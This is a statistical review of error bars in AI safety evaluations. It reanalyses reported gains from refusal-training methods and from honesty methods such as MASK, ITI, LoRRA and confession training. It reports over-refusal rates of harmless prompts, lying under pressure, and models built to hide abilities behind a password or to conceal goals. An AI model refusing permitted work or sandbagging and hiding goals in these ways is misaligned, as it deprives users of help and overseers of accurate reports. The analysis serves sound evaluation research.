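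But the checklist does not specify which source of error the bars must include. In the study by Huang and colleagues, "yes" means that the main figures show the average over three training seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation. The seeds changed the order and selection of the data, so the bars include some of the randomness in training, which many error bars leave out. They are also easy to misread, because three runs give a very rough estimate. A 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side, compared with one in the figures. And if all three models answer the same test prompts, the spread between them does not show how the result would change with other prompts.

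*HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on privacy, safety and security, refers in its checklist entry to standard deviations across responses to each question. These measure how consistently a model answers the same question, but not how much its average score depends on the questions chosen.

The same paper can also measure uncertainty differently in different experiments. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. It uses several random seeds for an experiment with a neural network. For the experiment with a large language model, it instead reports exact p-values from a two-sided binomial test, which calculates how often chance would produce a count at least as uneven as the observed one. This test can show that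 one trained model behaves differently from another, but not that the difference would persist if the models were retrained.

The next table shows which random errors are included in each kind of error measure.

| Error measure | Choice of prompts | Randomness in answers | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error or binomial test over prompts, one trained model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread of repeated answers to each question | No | Yes | No |
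| Spread over training seeds, same test prompts | No | Yes | Yes |

A complete error bar for a claim about a method would combine the first and third rows. The first row requires no further runs once the test is done, and neither the seed spread nor the answer spread can replace it. A reader who sees a "yes" on the checklist therefore still has to find out what the researchers varied.

### Whether greedy decoding makes error bars unnecessary

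Some researchers argue that their tests have no randomness to report because the model always picks its most probable word, a setting called greedy decoding or temperature zero. *DINGO* (2025), a paper on constraining the output of language models, uses this argument in its checklist to conclude that the results will not change between runs. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, describes the outputs as deterministic and concludes that "error bars do not apply". Neither is a safety paper, but the argument also matters for safety tests, where greedy decoding is common too.

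*EHRNote-ChatQA* ran each of its 22 models only once. The argument that greedy decoding makes repeated runs unnecessary applies only to the 15 models that used it. Five others ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the choice of words partly random, and two ran at their default setting because users can't change it. The scores for these seven models therefore include answer noise that nobody measured.

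Greedy decoding may not be perfectly repeatable either. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the ICLR conference website, lists hardware among the causes of variation in model tests. Processors can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering research, asks researchers to report the seed if the provider reveals it, but not to assume that it makes the result reproducible unless the provider guarantees this. The standard also asks for the exact model version and the date and time of the test, and it requires confidence intervals for all main performance measures.

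Suppose a model gives the same answers on every run and fails on 60 of 400 prompts. If a researcher splits the prompts at random into two halves of 200, one half might contain 33 of the failures and the other 27, which gives failure rates of 16.5% and 13.5%. The difference between the halves has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, all of it from the choice of prompts. On the full set of 400, the failure rate still has a standard error of 1.8 points.

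Greedy decoding doesn't remove randomness from training or from a randomised attack. Two models trained with different seeds could each give repeatable answers and still have different failure rates.

The argument holds for benchmark accuracy in NIST's sense, such as the claim that a particular model fails on 60 of 400 specific prompts. A company checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed list of requests may need only that. But a paper that recommends a method also makes a claim about other prompts and about models nobody has trained yet.

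The usual standard error assumes that the benchmark's makers drew the prompts at random, but in the audit by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their items. This doesn't justify leaving out the error bar, because choosing prompts that were easy to obtain doesn't make a score more certain and may bias it. The standard error is a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

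At least one safety study has used greedy decoding and clearly stated its statistical limits. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests whether speculative decoding makes models less safe. This technique speeds up answers by having a small model draft the next few words and a larger one check them. The study used greedy decoding throughout and collected almost 65,000 samples across two model families and six public benchmarks. Even with that many samples, the minimum detectable effect was 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points for each combination of conditions, and about 4.3 points for the pooled data, so the study would more likely than not have missed a true change of 5 points in a single combination.

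## Gains reported for refusal and harmlessness methods

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) both propose ways to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Both papers test on StrongREJECT and give scores for the untreated model, the treated model and several rival methods. Neither includes error bars in its results tables, so readers have to calculate them from the scores.

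### How the main families of method work

In supervised safety training, developers collect safe answers to harmful requests and train the model to reproduce them. SafeChain and STAR-1 take the answers, including the reasoning, from a larger model. DirectRefusal attaches the same thought to every refusal, so the model learns to refuse without reasoning. Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, in which the model writes its own training examples. Before each harmful request, they place an instruction stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. They then remove the answers that Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, labels unsafe, and train the model on the rest without the instruction.

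The instruction accounts for most of the gain. Lee and colleagues tried leaving it out. They generated five answers to each request and kept only the requests for which all five were safe. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.3% on a combined failure measure, compared with 19.6% for the untreated model and 4.5% for ThinkSafe. Without the instruction, the training data consists mostly of requests that the model already handles safely.

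In SAVeR², the model first trains on 100 examples of careful refusals. It then writes several answers to each request, and GPT-4o grades them on whether the reasoning recognises the risk, whether the text is harmless, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful alternatives. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe its progress with the log-margin:

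Δ = log(probability of the preferred answer / probability of the rejected answer)

DPO, a common form of preference training that dates from 2023, pushes Δ up, but less strongly as Δ grows. Under idealised conditions, Δ keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, Δ stops at (1/β) × log((1 − ε)/ε), where β is a setting that controls how quickly the push weakens. With IPO, another form, Δ stops at a fixed value. The variants thus all increase Δ and differ mainly in how far, which may be why their scores are often close. Two variants that Xu and colleagues built from this theory differed by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, or at most three answers per 500 prompts.

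Other methods edit the model's weights or activations directly, and a small edit can have a large effect if the ability to refuse is still in the model. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning training erases a model's earlier safety training or only masks it. They took two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are smaller models trained on that system's reasoning, and removed the neurons that mattered most for reasoning problems but not for safety data. Both models then gave fewer harmful answers, while removing a random 20% of neurons had no such effect. Their method, SafeReAct, keeps the neurons and trains a few layers so that the model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned version. A second training term keeps its activations on ordinary problems close to those of the original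 model.

Prompt-based defences add a reminder or an example to the user's request, and filters are separate classifiers that block requests or answers they label harmful. The choice of judge matters especially for filters, because if testers used the same classifier to filter and judge the answers, the measured attack success rate would be zero by construction.

Reported gains range from tens of points to less than one, depending more on what a method is compared with than on the family of methods it belongs to. Sun and colleagues tried DPO on a 7-billion-parameter (7B) distilled model that gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests. DPO lowered the rate to 8.3%, a gain of almost 40 points. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 8.0%, which differs from the DPO result by one request out of 313.

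### Twelve gains on StrongREJECT

The next table gives examples from two 2026 papers that propose refusal training for reasoning models. Both report scores on StrongREJECT's 313 requests for untreated models, treated models and rival methods. The table covers twelve models but is not exhaustive, and it leaves out filters, prompt-based defences and weight edits.

The failure rate is the percentage of requests without a jailbreak that received a harmful answer. The best rival is the method with the lowest failure rate on this benchmark, and a negative lead means the rival did better. The standard errors come from the unpaired formula. "R1" stands for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

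| Method and model | Untreated | Treated | Gain ± standard error | Ratio | Best rival | Lead ± standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR², R1 1.5B | 67.1 | 0.6 | 66.5 ± 2.7 | 24.7 | RealSafe-R1, 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.6 |
| SAVeR², R1 7B | 47.9 | 1.0 | 47.0 ± 2.9 | 16.3 | RealSafe-R1, 0.2 | −0.7 ± 0.6 | −1.2 |
| SAVeR², R1 14B | 23.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 ± 2.4 | 9.8 | Three methods, 0.0 | Tie | – |
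| ThinkSafe, R1 1.5B | 82.1 | 74.1 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 2.4 | SafeKey, 73.2 | −1.0 ± 3.5 | −0.3 |
| ThinkSafe, R1 7B | 63.6 | 41.9 | 21.7 ± 3.9 | 5.6 | DirectRefusal, 33.5 | −8.3 ± 3.9 | −2.2 |
| ThinkSafe, R1 8B | 54.0 | 26.5 | 27.5 ± 3.8 | 7.3 | DirectRefusal, 0.6 | −25.9 ± 2.5 | −10.2 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 0.6B | 66.5 | 33.9 | 32.6 ± 3.8 | 8.6 | DirectRefusal, 11.8 | −22.0 ± 3.2 | −6.8 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.1 | 9.6 | 26.5 ± 3.2 | 8.3 | DirectRefusal, 5.8 | −3.8 ± 2.1 | −1.8 |
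| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 4B | 8.3 | 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.6 | 5.0 | DirectRefusal and SafeKey, 3.2 | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 8B | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.2 ± 1.2 | 3.4 | STAR-1, 1.3 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 1.3 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 14B | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 ± 1.0 | 3.2 | DirectRefusal, 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 1.4 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 32B | 5.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 ± 1.3 | 3.7 | DirectRefusal, 0.3 | Tie | – |

All twelve gains over the untreated model are significant. When each new method is compared with its best rival, the new method is significantly better in only one row of the twelve, and the rival is significantly better in three. This comparison is slightly biased against the new methods, because the best score among several rivals is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

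### One row in full

The only significant lead is in the Qwen3 4B row. The untreated model failed on 26 of the 313 requests (8.31%), and after ThinkSafe it failed on one (0.32%).

gain = (26 − 1) / 313 = 8.0 points

standard error = √((0.083 × 0.917 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 313) = 1.6 points

effect-to-error ratio = 8.0 / 1.6 = 5.0

ThinkSafe failed on one of 313 requests and its two best rivals failed on ten each, so its lead is 9/313, or 2.9 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error of 1.04. The normal approximation is rough with so few failures, but the results are paired by request, which allows an exact test, and the lead is significant whether or not the rival also failed on the request that ThinkSafe failed. If it did, ThinkSafe did better than the rival on nine requests and worse on none, which gives a p-value of 0.004. If it did not, ThinkSafe did better on ten and worse on one, and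 the p-value is 0.012.

ThinkSafe also leads SafeKey on HarmBench. The percentages reported by Lee and colleagues match whole numbers of failures out of 602 prompts, more than the 400 in the usual test set. By that count, SafeKey failed on 195 prompts and ThinkSafe on 58, a gap of 22.8 percentage points, or about 10 standard errors.

These ratios leave out randomness from training, since each row compares single trained models. They also rest on one answer per harmful request, although Lee and colleagues drew eight answers to each mathematics question. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the test answers, so the model might have learned to produce answers that this particular classifier rates as safe. To check, Lee and colleagues filtered the data with a different classifier, WildGuard, and trained again. The new 4B model also failed on one StrongREJECT request,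 so the gain does not depend on using the same classifier to filter and judge.

Sun and colleagues checked their judge, Llama Guard, against human annotators, who agreed with it on 89.3% of the untreated model's answers and 99.0% of the treated model's. The annotators labelled every answer from the treated model safe. Even if all the disagreements for the untreated model went in one direction, they would change its score by only about 11 points, and the 7B model would still gain at least 36 points. But leads of less than a point over the best rival are much smaller than this possible error.

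### Gains shrink when the untreated model is safer

For the six Qwen3 models, the starting failure rate limits how large the gain in points can be. The next table gives the drop in each model's failure rate after ThinkSafe, both in points and relative to the starting rate.

| Qwen3 model | StrongREJECT, points | StrongREJECT, relative | HarmBench, points | HarmBench, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
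| 0.6B | 32.6 | 49% | 28.1 | 41% |
| 1.7B | 26.5 | 73% | 23.9 | 45% |
| 4B | 8.0 | 96% | 28.6 | 75% |
| 8B | 4.2 | 93% | 25.9 | 74% |
| 14B | 3.2 | 100% | 23.6 | 79% |
| 32B | 4.8 | 94% | 25.2 | 71% |

On StrongREJECT, ThinkSafe's gain falls from 33 points to between 3 and 5 as the models get larger, but the share of failures it removes rises from half to nearly all. The gain in points is smaller on the large models because they had fewer failures to begin with. The gains from SAVeR² also differ in points (66, 47 and 23), but each removes at least 98% of the failures.

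A gain of 8.0 points can also be a large or a small relative reduction in failures. Qwen3 4B dropped from 26 failures to 1, while the 1.5B distilled model dropped from 257 to 232, a relative reduction of 10%. The standard error is twice as large for the distilled model because its failure rate is closer to 50%, where scores vary most.

HarmBench gains barely shrink, because even the large untreated models fail on 30% or more of its prompts. All six gains are between 8 and 13 standard errors. The gains on StrongREJECT therefore shrink because that benchmark has become too easy for these models, and a harder one leaves room to measure an improvement.

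An easy benchmark is a bigger problem for comparisons with rival methods. In seven of the twelve rows, the best rival fails on fewer than six StrongREJECT requests, too few for a paired test to reach significance even if a new method fixed them all. For SAVeR² on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, even the comparison with the untreated model has this problem. StrongREJECT failures fell from three to none, which is not a significant gain. On WildJailbreak, a set of 250 machine-written jailbreaks, SAVeR² reduced the same model's failures from 40 to none, a gain of about 7 standard errors.

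### Where the leads over rivals come from

DirectRefusal has the lowest failure rate of ThinkSafe's rivals in seven rows, including one tie with SafeKey, but in those rows it also refused between 32% and 84% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. If DirectRefusal were excluded, ThinkSafe would lead STAR-1 on Qwen3 0.6B by 4.2 points, or 1.1 standard errors. It would still be significantly behind SafeKey on the 7B distilled model and STAR-1 on the 8B one.

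Lee and colleagues' overall score averages the failure rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak with the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. ThinkSafe has the best score on six of the seven models in their main experiments. Its leads on those six range from 3.6 to 12.3 points, or 2.7 to 16 standard errors using prompt counts inferred from the published percentages. On the seventh, the 8B distilled model, it trails STAR-1 by 5.5 points.

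The versions filtered with WildGuard give a rough idea of how much retraining changes the score. They differ from the original versions by at most 1.0 point on this average, less than a third of ThinkSafe's smallest lead. ThinkSafe's leads on the combined measure are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Unequal training data explains part of ThinkSafe's gains, however. The rival methods were trained on between 400 and 40,000 examples, following their original recipes. SafePath, which adds a short safety cue at the start of the reasoning, had the fewest. On Qwen3 8B, its combined failure score was 20.7%, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe. When Lee and colleagues gave SafePath the same prompts as ThinkSafe, its score fell to 11.5%. More than half of the original 16-point lead came from the amount of data. The remaining 7 points are better evidence for ThinkSafe's way of writing the examples.

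SAVeR² outperforms rival methods mainly in the model's reasoning rather than its final answers. Sun and colleagues average eight safety scores, and on the 7B model SAVeR² averages 92.8, compared with 87.4 for RealSafe-R1, the best rival. Two of the scores account for 4.8 points of the 5.4-point difference. One is the share of responses in which the reasoning correctly identifies the risk, which is 77.9% for SAVeR² and 54.9% for RealSafe-R1. The other is calculated using that share. In the same benchmark, 98.9% of SAVeR²'s final answers are safe, compared with 98.3% for RealSafe-R1 and 99.0% for another rival.

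The lead in reasoning is far too large to be sampling noise. It is also expected, because SAVeR² directly rewards the model for naming the risk in its reasoning. The lead could matter to developers who show the chain of thought to users, since harmful details can appear there even when the final answer is a refusal. It does not show that the final answers are safer than a rival's.

Final answers can differ more when models are under attack. Against GCG on AdvBench, SAVeR² resisted 96% of attempts and RealSafe-R1 resisted 89%. The published scores are whole percentages that do not fit AdvBench's full set of 520 requests, so the test probably used 100 requests. The 7-point lead would then be 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance.

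### The same rival in two papers

A method's lead over a rival also depends on how well the researchers ran the rival. Readers can check this by comparing results from the two papers, which test several of the same methods on the same distilled models and the same benchmark, StrongREJECT. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

| Model and method | Sun and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
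|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B, untreated | 67.1 | 82.1 |
| R1 1.5B, STAR-1 | 4.2 | 77.0 |
| R1 7B, untreated | 47.9 | 63.6 |
| R1 7B, SafeChain | 42.8 | 54.6 |
| R1 7B, SafeKey | 1.3 | 33.9 |
| R1 7B, STAR-1 | 1.0 | 47.9 |

The untreated models already differ by 15 or 16 points, about 4 standard errors, so training cannot explain this difference. The two teams may have used different versions of Llama Guard as the judge, or different settings for sampling the answers.

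The difference for STAR-1 is much larger. On the 7B model, it nearly eliminates harmful answers in the tests by Sun and colleagues but leaves almost half of them in those by Lee and colleagues, a gap of 47 points or 16 standard errors. The STAR-1 model also refused 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts in the first set of tests and 2.4% in the second, which suggests that training changed the model far less in the second case. Lee and colleagues trained every method with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. That may have weakened STAR-1, although neither paper tests this explanation.

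The two papers' results for STAR-1 differ by more than any lead in the table of twelve gains. Both papers may be accurate for their own set-ups. But an error bar computed within one paper cannot include this variation, and a claim to beat STAR-1 means little unless the reader knows which set-up of STAR-1 was used.

Small mistakes in the tables are another source of error. Sun and colleagues list an average safety score of 65.80 for the untreated 14B model, but its eight component scores average 60.80. They also report a StrongREJECT score of 99.78% for RealSafe-R1 on the 7B model, but no whole number of the 313 requests gives that percentage. Neither mistake changes a conclusion here, although the first is a 5-point error in the baseline.

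### Claims of no side effects

A method that makes a model safer may also make it refuse harmless requests or solve fewer problems. Papers often report that these side effects are small or absent because the scores hardly changed. But even when a change is not statistically significant, a side effect is still possible, and the confidence interval for the change shows how large it could be.

On Qwen3 4B, ThinkSafe raised the number of refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from two to seven, or from 0.8% to 2.8%. An interval for the increase, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −0.5 to 4.9 points. The result is compatible with no increase and with almost five extra refusals per hundred such prompts. These prompts are written to sound dangerous, so the increase would probably be much smaller in ordinary use.

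None of the nine models that Lee and colleagues treated shows a significant increase in refusals. Taken together, they suggest a small one:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 11 |
| R1 1.5B | 0 | 3 |
| R1 7B | 3 | 1 |
| R1 8B | 1 | 4 |
| Total out of 2,250 | 31 | 56 |

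Refusals rose in eight of the nine models, and the overall rate went from 1.4% to 2.5%. If the nine tests were independent, the increase would be 2.7 standard errors, but they all use the same 250 prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that. Lee and colleagues write that over-refusal is often below the untreated model's level, but their tables show this for only one model. The increase is probably not zero, but about one point on prompts chosen to sound dangerous is small compared with a gain of 20 points or more on HarmBench.

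Most papers use too few prompts to rule out a small increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose that a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts and a method doesn't change that rate. A researcher would need about 3,100 harmless prompts per model, twelve times as many as XSTest has, for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a one-point increase. The same problem applies to filters. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless requests has a 29% chance of blocking none in a sample of 250, but on a public chatbot it would still block harmless requests from many users.

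SAVeR² has a much clearer drawback. Its abstract claims both superior safety and "significantly lower over-refusal rates", but for the 7B model these results come from two different versions. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of a version trained without harmless requests that look dangerous. That version refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three benchmarks, compared with 4.7% for the untreated model. Adding harmless requests that look dangerous to the training data lowered over-refusal to 22.3% but also lowered the average share of safe answers from 99.0% to 96.0%.

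Sun and colleagues mean that over-refusal is lower than with most rival methods, and this is well supported. STAR-1 refused 35.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 22.3% for the better version of SAVeR², a difference of 3.6 standard errors even if each benchmark had only 100 prompts. On the same assumption, that version's over-refusal was almost 18 points higher than the untreated model's, a difference of at least 6.8 standard errors. Switching to SAVeR² would therefore reduce over-refusal for a developer who already uses STAR-1, but greatly increase it for one with an untreated model.

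### Whether the model still reasons as well

Sun and colleagues also claim to eliminate the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. During training, SAVeR² calculates one update that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

corrected safety update = g_s − (min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

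Here g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and reasoning, and g_s · g_r is negative when they conflict. To a first approximation, the corrected update cannot harm performance on the reasoning objective. This guarantee applies only to very small steps and only to the training objective, so experiments are needed to test whether the model keeps its abilities on other problems.

For the 14B model, the average over five tests of general ability rose from 73.35 to 73.84. The average weights the five tests equally, although one, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The standard error of the change is about 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 5.9. Pairing the results by question might narrow this interval, but the unpaired data do not rule out a substantial loss.

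The average also hides changes in opposite directions. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 3.1 points, from 67.65% to 64.55%, but solving 21 AIME problems instead of 20 added 3.3 points to its AIME score, which cancelled the drop in the average. If the MMLU score covers the full test of about 14,000 questions, the drop is more than 5 standard errors, so the loss is real. Sun and colleagues report a fall in MMLU from 86.63% to 85.29% for their 671B model, which is about 3 standard errors on the same assumption.

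Removing the correction tests its effect more directly. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on 500 mathematics problems, and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on 166 coding problems. Both differences are in the expected direction, but at 1.4 and 0.2 standard errors in unpaired comparisons, they are too small to establish that the correction preserves reasoning.

Lee and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that ThinkSafe preserves reasoning, because it consists of nine score changes rather than one. The average score on four reasoning benchmarks fell slightly for four of the nine models and rose for five. The changes ranged from −1.0 to +3.5 points, with a mean of +0.8. Treating the models as independent gives a 95% interval for the mean from about −0.5 to +2.1. The models share the same test questions, so the true interval is somewhat wider, but a large average loss is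 unlikely.

By contrast, prompt-based defences can have an uncertain benefit and an obvious drawback. Li and colleagues tried a defence called Self-Remind on two distilled models. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, harmful answers fell from 33% to 27% on one model and from 45% to 34% on the other, drops of 0.9 and 1.6 standard errors. The drops on AdvBench were larger, from 29% to 13% and from 29% to 17%, so the defence probably works. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to 75% and from 92% to 83%. Both losses would be more than 4 standard errors even if the test had used only 500 questions.

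## Gains reported for honesty methods

Gains in honesty are harder to interpret than gains in refusal. A refusal test can judge a harmful answer by its content alone, but an honesty test also has to establish the model's beliefs, because a false answer is a lie only if it contradicts them. Many benchmarks check only the answers, so a method can raise scores on them without making a model more honest.

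### What the benchmarks count as a failure

TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, counts any false answer as a failure, whether the model was ignorant or knew better.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate lying from ignorance. Each of MASK's 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public, has a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. In one, the model plays a campaign worker whose candidate has broken a promise, and a voter asks about it. The testers also ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief is a lie, while a model that sincerely states a false belief is inaccurate but honest. The main score is

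honesty score = 1 − (number of lies / number of items)

Sycophancy tests measure whether a model gives in to the user's opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer. The model fails if it picks that answer.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published anti-scheming training, a method meant to reduce covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule during an agent task and hides the fact. Another approach is to train the model to admit what it did. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model writes a confession after its main answer, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via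 Confessions*, GPT-5 had to report on its own compliance in a quarter of its training. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the misbehaviour went unconfessed in 4.4% of cases on average. If that figure came from 250 cases, its 95% interval would run from 2.5% to 7.7%, and with 1,000 cases from 3.3% to 5.9%. Because the training rewards the report and not the conduct, a model could misbehave often and still have a low rate of unconfessed misbehaviour.

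### Seven gains over an untreated model

Ren and colleagues tested two methods in the next table. One places a one-line instruction to be honest and truthful before the scenario. The other, LoRRA, trains a small set of added weights so that the model's activations resemble those it has when instructed to be honest.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, left the weights alone. They trained a simple classifier on each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to tell true answers from false ones. While the model writes, their method (ITI) shifts the most informative heads in the "true" direction:

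new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer only tokens (words or parts of words) whose activations lie on the dishonest side of a threshold. Their StTP method moves the activation to a fixed point on the honest side. StMP reflects it across the threshold instead, so an activation just below the threshold hardly moves.

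In activation consistency training (ACT), Irpan and colleagues trained models so that their activations on a question that includes the user's opinion match those on the same question without it. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models on conversations in which the assistant admits that it was given a harmful instruction or that it lied earlier. They tested the models in five settings, described below.

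The columns are the same as in the earlier table for refusal methods, plus the number of items. "Untreated" and "treated" are failure rates in percent. A failure is a lie on MASK, a false answer on TruthfulQA, or a sycophantic answer on MMLU. A dash means the row has no figure for a rival.

| Method and model | Items | Untreated | Treated | Gain ± standard error | Ratio | Best rival | Lead ± standard error | Ratio |
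|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, Alpaca, TruthfulQA | 817 | 67.5 | 34.9 | 32.6 ± 2.3 | 13.9 | – | – | – |
| Honesty prompt, Llama 2 7B, MASK | 1,500 | 21.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 ± 1.3 | 9.4 | LoRRA, 14.9 | 5.6 ± 1.2 | 4.7 |
| LoRRA, Llama 2 7B, MASK | 1,500 | 21.5 | 14.9 | 6.6 ± 1.4 | 4.7 | Prompt, 9.3 | −5.6 ± 1.2 | −4.7 |
| Honesty prompt, Llama 2 13B, MASK | 1,500 | 24.7 | 15.9 | 8.8 ± 1.5 | 6.0 | LoRRA, 11.6 | −4.3 ± 1.3 | −3.4 |
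| LoRRA, Llama 2 13B, MASK | 1,500 | 24.7 | 11.6 | 13.1 ± 1.4 | 9.4 | Prompt, 15.9 | 4.3 ± 1.3 | 3.4 |
| StTP, Llama 3.3 70B, MASK | 1,000 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 27.6 ± 2.0 | 13.8 | StMP, 24.5 | 5.7 ± 1.8 | 3.1 |
| ACT, Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | about 7,300 | 51 | 36 | 15 ± 0.8 | 18 | – | – | – |

The standard errors come from the unpaired formula and depend on two assumptions about the number of items. For StTP, the assumption is that Herbster and colleagues used MASK's full public set. For ACT, it is that there were about 7,300 questions, a number inferred from the width of the 95% bootstrap interval that Irpan and colleagues give for the share of answers that resist the user's opinion (62.9% to 65.1%). The untreated figure for ACT comes from a preliminary experiment and is given as a whole percentage.

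Every gain is at least 4.7 times its standard error, so chance in the choice of prompts does not explain any of them. The standard errors on MASK are probably a little too small, because one type of scenario extends another, so the items are not fully independent. The automated judge is another source of error. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their results agreed with the judge's in 86.4% of cases, so the smaller gains would be in doubt if a method changed the direction of the judge's mistakes.

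A method's lead on one model may not hold on another. On Llama 2 7B, the honesty prompt beats LoRRA by 4.7 standard errors, but on Llama 2 13B, LoRRA beats the prompt by 3.4. Both leads are too large to be sampling noise, so either the better method depends on the model, or LoRRA's result varies with the training run. Irpan and colleagues found a similar reversal. DPO was extremely effective against sycophancy on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they tested, but was the worst of their methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

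Herbster and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the baseline score varies. Their untreated Llama 3.3 70B scores 53.6% for honesty in one experiment, and the aligned model in another experiment scores 56.3%. Ren and colleagues report 55.1% for the model. These differences are small compared with a gain of 27.6 points, but they are about half the size of StTP's lead over StMP.

Sampling one answer per prompt also misses some lies. Ren and colleagues sent each pressure prompt ten times and counted an item as a lie if any answer was one. This raised the measured lie rate from 21.5% to 38.2% for Llama 2 7B and from 26.6% to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured the honesty prompt and LoRRA by the single-answer count, so it is unclear how much either method reduces occasional lies.

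### Anthropic's five settings

Wang and colleagues tested their methods in five settings where models lie in known ways. Two use the public Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of these is part of MASK, and in the other, Harm Pressure, Claude gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to have a harmful purpose. For the other three, Anthropic trained models to hide their mathematical ability unless the prompt contains a password, to hide a coded instruction they are following, or to hide a goal of pleasing the system that scores their answers.

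The untreated models were honest in 27% of cases on average. Training on the confessions raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%. Wang and colleagues show standard errors in their charts, calculated as

standard error of the average = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + σ₅²) / 5

where each σ is the standard error in one setting. Even if each setting had only 100 queries, the 25-point gain from training would have a standard error of at most 3.2 points, for a ratio of about 8. The additional 13 points from the prompt would be about 4 standard errors.

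The formula treats the five settings as fixed, so it does not show how well the method would work in a sixth. Results vary a lot between settings: with the best method, honesty is near or above 80% in three of them, but in the hidden-goal setting, training alone reaches 36% and prompting alone 10%. Suppose the gains in the five settings had a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error across settings would then be 20/√5, or about 9 points, and the 25-point gain would be 2.8 standard errors, which is barely significant with five observations. More queries per setting would not reduce this uncertainty.

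The untreated honesty rate on Harm Pressure is 0% because Wang and colleagues kept only questions that Claude answered correctly for an innocent user and wrongly for a harmful one. Almost any disturbance to the model might therefore raise the rate. To check for this, they trained the models on unrelated material, including computer code and ordinary web text. Training on confessions had a clearly larger effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the average gain.

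### What later tests made of inference-time intervention

ITI halved Alpaca's failures on TruthfulQA, but Li and colleagues had used labelled answers from TruthfulQA itself to find the "true" directions. They describe a smaller but nonzero improvement on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions.

Later researchers mostly kept steering but changed how they apply it. ITI steers every answer with the same strength, which can turn a correct answer into a false one. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reported better results than ITI on TruthfulQA with a method that adjusts its strength to the answer. Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering harmed their models' general abilities more than their selective methods did, although the best honesty scores from uniform steering were comparable to those from the selective methods.

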